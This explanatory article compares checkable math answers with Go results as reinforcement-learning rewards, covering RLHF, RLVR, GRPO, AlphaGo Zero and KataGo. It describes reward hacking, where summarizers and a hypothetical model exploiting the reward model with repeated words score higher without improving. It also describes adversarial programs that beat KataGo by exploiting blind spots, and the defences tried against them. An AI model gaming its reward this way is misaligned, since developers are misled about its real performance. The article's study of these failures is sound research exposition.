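# Checkable Answers in Mathematics and Wins in Go as Training Signals for Reasoning Models

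## What a reward signal is and why mathematics is compared with Go

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does with a number, called the reward, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The method won wide attention through AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, which in May 2017 beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in all three games of a match. Since late 2024, AI companies have used reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics, and researchers often explain this training by comparing it with AlphaGo's. The result of a Go game and the answer to a sum can both be scored without relying on anyone's opinion.

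### Policies, attempts and rewards

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions is a policy, so a language model is a policy before anyone trains it with rewards. One complete output of the policy is an attempt: a written solution, or, for a Go program, a whole game. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the basic goal as

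$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where x is a prompt, y is an attempt drawn from the policy π, and r is the reward. In words: find the policy whose attempts earn the most on average.

Suppose a model attempts the same problem eight times, and two attempts earn a reward of 1 while the other six earn 0. The training procedure calculates and applies small changes to the model's parameters that make the two successful sequences of tokens more probable. The model has to find a good solution itself, without being shown one, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. The researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes the procedure as a cycle in which the trainer samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and goes back over the same questions.

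In Go, the reward can come from the result of a finished game. In its first game against Ke Jie, AlphaGo played White and won by half a point after 289 moves. The winner was the player with the higher total after the board was counted and White received 7.5 points as compensation for moving second. A training procedure could give White a reward of 1 for that game and Black a reward of −1, and these rewards would be the same if White had won by a large margin.

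In Lambert's example, the model must add up all prime numbers below 20, which gives 77. A short program extracts the final number from the model's solution, compares it with a stored reference answer of 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Any rule, program or model that does this job is called a checker. Like a game of Go, the sum yields an outcome reward, which depends only on the end result, so a clumsy step on the way to 77 gets the same credit as a clever one. Some training methods partly address this with a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to be expected from a given position or partial solution.

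A summary is harder to score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used posts from Reddit. In one of them, a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One summary mentions the nerves and the bicycle ride there, while another leaves both out. Many readers would prefer one of the two, but there is nothing on the page to count and no stored answer to compare them with.

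### Training on human preferences

People can choose the better of two summaries much more easily than they can write an ideal one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to turn such choices into a reward at the scale modern neural networks need. The field calls this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Stiennon and colleagues went about it as follows. They paid people to read a post and two summaries and pick the better one, and ended up with 64,832 comparisons. On these they trained a reward model, a neural network that gives every summary a score and predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

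$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two summaries have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers the first. If the first leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices that people made. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to the Elo ratings of chess players. In the last step, the summarizing model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model, which imitates human choices, replaces human judges, so no person reads these summaries during training.

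The reward in this last step also includes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. The penalty is included because the reward model was trained on only a limited range of summaries, and its scores may be useless outside that range.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to copy human examples. But when Stiennon and colleagues loosened the penalty and let training optimise the reward further, quality rose for a while and then fell, until the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. Part of the problem was that the reward model already favoured longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4%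 of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Raising a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

### Karpathy's argument from Go

In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a short polemic called *RLHF is just barely RL*. Its central example is AlphaGo, which was trained to win at Go, which is what its makers wanted it to do. Karpathy imagines training it on human preferences instead. People would compare two board positions and say which they like better. A reward model would be fitted to 100,000 such answers, and the program would train to reach positions that the model scores highly.

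He expected this to fail for two reasons. Raters can like a losing position, because their preferences are only a proxy for winning. Much worse, in his view, the program would soon find positions unlike any the raters had judged that the reward model happened to score extremely highly. Further training would then only make the program better at finding the reward model's errors.

Karpathy argued that language models are in this position. Their reward model is a "vibe check" that scores what raters tend to like, not whether the problem was solved correctly. If training continues for more than a few hundred or a few thousand steps, the model may start to answer all sorts of prompts with "The the the the the the", because the reward model for some reason gives that a high score. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but new ones appear. He still thought RLHF had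 some use, because most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, and RLHF makes use of that ability.

The Go version is a thought experiment, but Christiano and colleagues had run a quite similar experiment seven years earlier. They used simulated robots and Atari video games, which have true scores, but hid the scores from the learning program and used them only to grade it. On the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. The Atari games were harder, and training on human preferences usually produced somewhat worse results than training on the score. In Qbert, the program trained on preferences never got past the first level. The second problem Karpathy worried about also occurred. When the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start, the program for the tennis-like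 game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to very long rallies.

In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, a program that learned from human raters beat the same kind of program trained on the true score. A beginner steering at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the score gave the program little to learn from, while the human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

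A true objective can train a program poorly if success is too rare, and human ratings can work better when the raters understand the task and the program does not yet. AlphaGo is the reverse case, because once a program plays better than its raters, their preferences are weak evidence about which of two strong moves wins. That seems a good reason to accept Karpathy's conclusion for Go, but not necessarily for every task.

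Karpathy also wrote in his post that nobody had yet convincingly achieved "production-grade" reinforcement learning of the AlphaGo kind on a language model in an open domain and at scale. The obstacle was the reward, because it was unclear how to score a joke or the summary of an article objectively. OpenAI released its model o1 the following month, and the software developer Simon Willison, writing with more than a year's hindsight, counts that as the start of the new wave in his review of 2025 (Willison, 2025). From January 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, and its successors made Karpathy's remark completely out of date. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* credits training on checkable rewards with most of that year's progress in capabilities. The breakthrough came from mathematics and code, where people already knew how to check an answer, rather than from the jokes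 and summaries he had asked about.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The usual name for this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a public recipe for the later stages of training a language model, coined it in November 2024. Their definition is short. Keep the setup of RLHF, including the penalty for drifting, but throw out the reward model and put a checking function in its place:

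$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set α to 10 after pilot runs and did not change it. The training set held 29,946 prompts: 7,473 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, 7,500 harder problems from the MATH dataset, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can test.

By later standards the gains were small. The model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K's test problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH's. The model with 70 billion stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. In a side experiment, adding a reward model's score to the checked reward gave noisier results than the check alone, and worse ones on GSM8K, much as Karpathy's argument would suggest. Checking answers to word problems measures that skill exactly but a model's other skills only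 roughly, so training still needed a penalty for moving far from the starting model. When Lambert and colleagues relaxed this penalty and the model moved far, its average across all their tests usually dropped.

The idea behind RLVR is older than the name. Lambert calls learning from whether an answer is correct almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and several projects had tried it on language models from 2022 on. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular and that it now underlies most open reasoning models. These are downloadable models that write out long chains of working before they answer. Lambert tells his students in *Lecture 5* that the neat division between RLHF and RLVR is mainly for teaching. Developers today mix both kinds of reward with others.

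### What counts as ground truth

The Tülu team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but dropped the name because many checkable tasks have no single correct answer to store. For example, many different programs correctly compute Fibonacci numbers, and a test can accept any of them that returns 55 for the tenth number.

A label is ground truth only relative to a stated criterion. AlphaGo, playing White, beat Ke Jie by half a point under rules that give White 7.5 points for moving second. With the 6.5 points that Japanese and Korean rules give, the same count would have made Ke Jie the winner by half a point. The primes below 20 add up to 77, but a model that answers 77 may not have reasoned soundly, since it can make two mistakes that cancel out. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the criterion is valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached by flawed steps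 is a checker error.

Even summary writing has a ground truth of sorts. Stiennon and colleagues defined their "ground-truth task" as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Paid raters' choices were a noisy measure of those judgments, since raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the standard itself was somewhat imprecise. For any reward, in Go as much as in mathematics, the first step is therefore to settle what makes a label true.

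Even when a problem has one undisputed answer, the person or program that checks responses can label them wrongly. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may accept "1/2" and reject "0.5", though the two are equal. The reward can therefore contain errors, and training will reinforce whatever the checker accepts.

Go and mathematics also differ in their supply of problems. A Go program can play against copies of itself, a practice known as self-play, so each improvement gives it a stronger opponent and new positions to learn from. A fixed set of math problems does not get harder as the model improves. In trial runs on GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues had their model work through the same 7,473 word problems about thirteen times.

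## How the result of a Go game becomes a training label

In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that had learned Go without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it began with random moves and improved only by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) tells her reinforcement learning students that the original AlphaGo consisted of fairly standard pieces. AlphaGo Zero has fewer pieces than the original, with one neural network, one search procedure and one rule for scoring the finished board.

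### One game of self-play

The network takes a board position with its recent history and returns both a policy and a value. The policy, p, is a list of probabilities for every possible move, including a pass. The value, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. A v of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Before every move, the program explores continuations with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves. At each step it picks a move that has led to good positions so far, or one that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates v there, and the program updates the running average of every move along the line with this estimate. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600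 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then counted how often the search had tried each move. If 1,120 simulations began with move A, 320 with B and 160 with C, the search probabilities, written π, are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program drew its move at random from π so that games would differ. After that, it played the move the search had tried most often.

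Suppose both players pass after 210 moves and Black wins under the scoring rule. The program stores 210 records, one per turn, each with the position, the search probabilities π and the result z for the player to move. z is +1 in the 105 positions where it was Black's turn and −1 in the 105 where it was White's. The program then adjusts the network using positions drawn at random from the most recent 500,000 games, and the adjusted network plays the next games.

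Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same procedure to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Chess and shogi allow draws, so z could also be 0, and v became a prediction of the average result. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

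### The loss function

Both programs adjust the network to reduce one number, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (z − v)² measures the error in the predicted result. If v is 0.2 and the player to move wins (z = 1), the term is 0.8² = 0.64. If that player loses (z = −1), it is 1.2² = 1.44. Over many games, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of z, so v should settle near 0.2 for positions from which the player to move wins 60% of the time.

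The term −π·log p compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search. With π at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 as above, and p at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is about 0.89. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if p matched π exactly. The network thus learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search found after 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from these better suggestions and can find even better moves.

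The last term adds up the squares of all the network's parameters, θ, and multiplies the sum by a constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This keeps the parameters small and makes it harder for the network to memorize individual games.

The result z appears only in the first term, so no move becomes more probable just because its player won. The result changes v, which changes what later searches find, and those searches change the move probabilities. The search also provides far more detail than the result does. A 19-by-19 board has 361 points, so π gives targets for 362 options on every turn, including the pass. The 210-move game produces 210 sets of these targets and a single win or loss.

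These lists are useful as targets because the search plays much better than the network alone. In the final program, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of only 200 points on this scale means winning about three games in four.

### Why a program can score the board

Human players usually stop a game before playing out every capture. Some stones are "dead", meaning that they could not escape capture if play went on, and the players simply remove them. Under Nihon Ki-in's *The Japanese Rules* (1989), the official rules in Japan, a game ends through "confirmation and agreement by the two players" about which stones are alive. If the players then discover a move that would change the result and cannot agree to end the game, both lose. Under the American Go Association's concise rules (AGA, 1991), players who disagree resume play. If they still disagree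 after passing again, all remaining stones count as alive.

A training run with millions of games cannot rely on such discussions. AlphaGo Zero used the Tromp-Taylor rules instead. *The game of Go*, by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, sets out these rules in ten short statements. The game ends after two consecutive passes. A player scores one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that "reaches" only her colour. An empty intersection reaches a colour if a path through neighbouring empty intersections leads to a stone of that colour. A program can trace these paths without judging which stones are dead.

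The difference can decide a game. Suppose Black has walled off eleven points, and one helpless white stone sits among them. Human players would agree that the stone is dead, so Black would count all eleven points. If both sides pass under Tromp-Taylor rules with the stone still there, the ten empty points reach both colours and count for neither player, while White gets one point for the stone. This reduces Black's lead by twelve points. To avoid this, Black has to capture the stone before passing. Doing so loses no points under these rules, because a stone inside one's own territory counts as much as the empty point it fills.

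Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues chose this rule for training because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the boundaries are settled. They used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games. Japanese scoring is harder to program. KataGo, an open-source Go program, handles it by adding two "cleanup" phases after the normal end of the game, in which the players can capture dead stones without losing points. Its rules describe this only as an attempt to match most human rulings. The exact label therefore depends on people having first replaced an understanding between players with a definition that a program can apply. DeepMind's later system AlphaProof could use a similar method because proof assistants supply such a definition in mathematics.

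To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its value estimates marked as clearly lost, so some of its labels came from resignations instead of scored final boards. Because a wrong resignation would give the wrong label to every position in the game, the team had the program play 10% of games to the end. They used these games to set the resignation threshold so that false alarms, games it could still have won, stayed below 5%.

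Designers also decide whether to reward the margin of victory as well as the win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* bases the reward only on who won, but *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) adds a bonus for the margin to encourage more active play. Its formula gives a reward of about 5.4 for winning by half a point and about 8.0 for winning by 30.5 points. Both designs apply Tromp-Taylor scoring exactly, but they train for slightly different goals.

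### Who won, and which moves were good

Once people have fixed the scoring rule, the winner of a finished game is certain, but the result doesn't show whether a particular move was good. Black may have blundered on its 57th move and won only because White made a worse mistake later. The training label z is still +1 for every position where it was Black's turn.

Suppose that, between players of the program's current strength, move A leads to a win in 55% of games and move B in 50%. If the program plays one game with each move, there is a 22.5% chance that A loses and B wins, which makes the worse move look better. There is a 27.5% chance of the opposite, and a 50% chance that both games have the same result. Since z is 1 for a win and -1 for a loss, its true average is 0.10 after A and 0 after B. With 100 games for each move, chance typically shifts the difference between the measured averages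 by about 0.14, which is more than the true difference of 0.10. With 10,000 games for each, the typical shift is about 0.014, which is small enough to show that A is better.

The 2016 version of AlphaGo trained its policy directly on game results, which are noisy evidence of how good each move was. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) explains that each update made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable, regardless of their quality. This method is closer than AlphaGo Zero's to the way language models are trained on checked answers. The trained policy won more than 80% of its games against the version it had started from, which imitated human experts.

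A position from the middle of a game will hardly ever come up 10,000 times, so the network has to combine evidence from similar positions. For learning to predict the winner, these positions are much more useful if they come from different games. When the 2016 team trained a value network on complete human games, the network memorized the outcomes, because successive positions differed by a single stone but shared one label. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

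David Wu, the creator of KataGo, trained it on more than the win or loss from each game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) explains that a network given only the result can only "guess" which part of the board lost the player the game. KataGo therefore also learns to predict the final score and the owner of every point. If it misjudges the lower left corner, the error appears in its ownership predictions for that corner. In a test run without these extra targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The extra targets are as exact as the result, because the program already works out who owns each point when it scores the board.

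Averaging removes luck, but the average still depends on who is playing. A v of 0.2 means the player to move wins 60% of games when the current program plays both sides. With perfect play, the same position might be a certain win or loss.

### What self-play adds

All of AlphaGo Zero's training games began from the same empty board. The program chose the first 30 moves of each game with some randomness and added random noise to its search, which was enough to keep producing new positions. The three-day run generated 4.9 million games, and nobody had to collect or label any of them.

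Self-play also keeps the result uncertain, and therefore informative, because a program is always nearly evenly matched against a copy of itself. When two players are evenly matched, the result of a game carries one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. If one of them wins 99% of the time, the result carries only about 0.08 bits on average. To make sure the copies improved, AlphaGo Zero's trainers used a new version to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network.

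After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours, it played that version under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match and won 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialized chips against its opponent's 48. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

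For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. This network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It was late to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, which human beginners learn in their first lessons.

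### Opponents that beat KataGo without playing well

A program that beats every professional could still have weaknesses that neither it nor its copies ever exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo, using the same kind of search and win-or-loss label that KataGo was trained with. KataGo stayed fixed, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, it first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

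The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won because KataGo passed too early, when it seemed to be far ahead but had not yet captured the adversary's scattered stones. The adversary then passed too, and under Tromp-Taylor rules it had more points. KataGo had trained on these rules, so these were real defeats by the criterion that produced its labels. Wang and colleagues had also switched off its options for human-style play, which counts against some observers' suspicion that it was simply following human custom. They suspected this because a human player might have passed in the same position and expected to win. Once the researchers barred KataGo from passing until its territory was secure, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

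The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected KataGo. It exploited a weakness unrelated to how people count the score: KataGo misjudges certain large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99% confidence until about one move before it loses the whole group, a loss that any Go player would recognize. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 95.7% of games, and 97.3% with the passing safeguard removed. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

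Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied its games and learned to use the weakness without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage over human players. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 (*The Epoch Times*, Taiwanese edition, 2026), he had a two-stone head start in every game and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026).

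According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Ke Jie said in a livestream the following month that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this kind of weakness. His claim is speculative but not absurd. In a separate experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, an attacker won 65% of its games against a private replica of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move.

### Attempts at a defence

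From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the troublesome ring shapes. The known adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, and also tested two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences.

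| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-shaped starting positions, December 2023 network | New version of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Unrelated attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring-shaped starting positions, May 2024 network | New version of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
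| Same network | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | New version of the ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, and its training stalled there, though the attacker had used less than 5% of the defender's training computation. The variations that defeated KataGo look minor to people, who can defend against one about as easily as another. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning what they have in common.

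The vision transformer's defeat makes it unlikely that the type of network is the cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. Idealized forms of self-play converge in theory on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore some kinds of position, because both sides misjudge them in the same way and neither steers towards them. Even if the scoring rule labels every game correctly, the program may learn nothing about games it does not play. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks that take less computation. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

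## How a checked answer changes a model

A program can apply the scoring rule of Go to a board that nobody has seen before. Most training on mathematics relies on a more limited check, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, so a person or an earlier computation must have solved the problem first.

### From a written solution to a reward

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its first reasoning models. It includes part of a model's attempt to find the sum of the real solutions of an equation with a constant *a* greater than 1.

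$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$$

The equation has one real solution, so the sum is just that solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. Suppose a dataset stores this expression as the reference answer and a model attempts the problem eight times.

An obvious first move is to square both sides twice, which gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. This equation has four real solutions, but three of them do not solve the original equation. In one attempt, the model adds all four and answers 0. In another, it discards two of the false solutions, misses the third and answers −1. In a more careful attempt, it finds the right solution but writes it as √(a − 3/4) − 1/2.

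The checker must first find the answer in a text that may run to thousands of words, so the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using a standard formatting command that the checker searches for. An attempt without the box usually receives no reward, even if the mathematics is right. The checker then normalizes the answer by removing meaningless differences, such as extra spaces or different ways of typing the same fraction.

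The checker then tests whether the two answers are equivalent. The simplest test compares them character by character, but it would wrongly reject √(a − 3/4) − 1/2. A numeric test substitutes a number for a. When a = 3, the reference answer and the careful attempt both equal 1, while the other two attempts remain 0 and −1. The checker should try several numbers, because the wrong answer a − 2 also equals 1 when a = 3. A symbolic test uses computer algebra to subtract one expression from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. According to the supplement to the DeepSeek paper, the company used the free algebra program SymPy to compare expressions when it selected correct solutions for a later training stage. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used Math-Verify, a ready-made checker for mathematical answers, to supply the rewards when they compared several training methods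 in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*.

Some developers change the problems to make checking easier. For *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a language model rewrote questions so that every answer became an integer and the checker only had to compare two integers. If the original answer had the form (p + √q)/r, the new question asked for p + q + r. With a = 6, the equation above has the solution (−1 + √21)/2, so a rewritten version would have the answer −1 + 21 + 2 = 22.

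Finally, the checker returns the reward. DeepSeek used 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Other teams use more values. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reproduction of DeepSeek's method that gives 2 for a full match, −1.5 for an answer that doesn't match and −2 if the checker can't find or read an answer. A separate reward is 1 if the attempt has the required format and −1 if it doesn't. All of these schemes can mark a correct attempt as wrong or a wrong one as correct.

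### Where reference answers come from

Contests are a convenient source of problems because the organizers publish answer keys. The DAPO team assembled about 17,000 problems with answers from the web and official competition sites, partly by hand. NuminaMath, the dataset that Xiong and colleagues used, has about 860,000 problems, ranging from Chinese high-school exercises to international olympiad problems. DeepSeek trained on 26,000 math exam and competition questions, and for a later stage added science and logic questions from textbooks and online collections.

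Datasets this large need cleaning. In *BV-Blend*, Chang, Wu and Chang (2026) started with 94,000 problems derived from NuminaMath, most of them with solutions that Math-Verify had already accepted. They removed problems whose answers the checker could not verify or whose sample solutions were too long, and kept 45,000.

Developers can also build a problem around a known answer. For example, they can make a cipher puzzle by encrypting a sentence, which is then the answer. DeepSeek used cipher, logic and arithmetic puzzles. It also used questions derived from competitive programming, where running a correct program on an input gives the answer.

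In each case, people or computers established the correct answer before training began, and the checker only compares new attempts with it. If that answer is wrong, the checker rewards every attempt that matches it. The method also can't use a problem that nobody has solved, or one whose solution is an argument instead of a short expression. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

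### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A reward of 1 does not show how much a model should change. A correct answer to a problem that the model nearly always solves teaches it little, while a rare success on a hard problem may be worth a large adjustment. DeepSeek's method for taking this into account is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company introduced in 2024 with an earlier model, DeepSeekMath. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training program gives every attempt an advantage, A, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

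$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ is the mean reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Suppose two of the eight attempts at the algebra problem are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58.

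| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and the rarer result gets the ones furthest from zero. The size of the reward makes no difference because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so rewards of 10 and 0, or of 1 and −1, would produce the same table.

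The training program then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. To prevent a few attempts from changing the model too much, it tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its old one, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

"Clip" replaces any value outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt by more than 20% brings no further gain. This limit is tighter for unusual tokens than for common ones. *DAPO* explains that a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the limit applies, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. This makes it hard for a model to take up an unusual idea that worked. In the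 DAPO team's first runs, the attempts in some groups soon became nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one unchanged.

GRPO's standard form keeps RLHF's penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek set this penalty very low and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. The DAPO team dropped the penalty because it thought a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

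### When every attempt gets the same reward

If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model has used computing time to write eight solutions but learns nothing from them.

On hard problems, a model's attempts often all fail. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the probability that eight attempts all fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Even with the 16 attempts per problem that DeepSeek used, it is about 85%. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, argues that the training worked because the base model was already a decent guesser.

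The usual remedy is to discard groups in which all attempts earned the same reward and sample other problems until the batch is full. If a model solved every problem 1% of the time, the trainer would need about 13 groups of eight, or roughly 104 attempts, to find one usable group. Even so, the DAPO team found that training reached the same accuracy sooner with this filtering. When the team added its changes to GRPO one at a time, filtering came last and brought the largest gain, raising accuracy from 42% to 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

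Xiong and colleagues found that avoiding all-wrong groups accounts for most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler method called Reinforce. Their version of Reinforce gives a correct attempt +1 and a wrong one −1, with no comparison within the group, so when the model never solves a problem, training makes all of its attempts less likely. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.6% on three sets of mathematics problems before training, 53.9% after Reinforce and 56.3% after GRPO. Reinforce reached 56.4% when the researchers discarded all-wrong and all-correct groups. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, had little effect.

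Filtering discards the hardest problems along with others, though the model may have the most to learn from them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering confines training to a narrow range of medium difficulty, and proposes giving hard problems more attempts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but increases the advantage of the rare correct attempts on hard problems.

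Chang and colleagues found a way to use the uniform groups. Their method sorts problems by similarity and keeps a running record of rewards for each kind. If the model has solved 10% of similar problems, the recorded rewards have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the method relied fully on this record, each attempt in an all-wrong group would get an advantage of (0 − 0.1)/0.3 ≈ −0.33. Reinforce would give −1, a much larger penalty, which may be why Xiong and colleagues found such groups harmful and Chang and colleagues did not. On six sets of mathematics problems, the new method averaged 51.7%, against 45.5% for GRPO.

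Developers can also adjust the difficulty in advance by removing problems that the model always or never solves. They may have to repeat this as the model improves. In Go, self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

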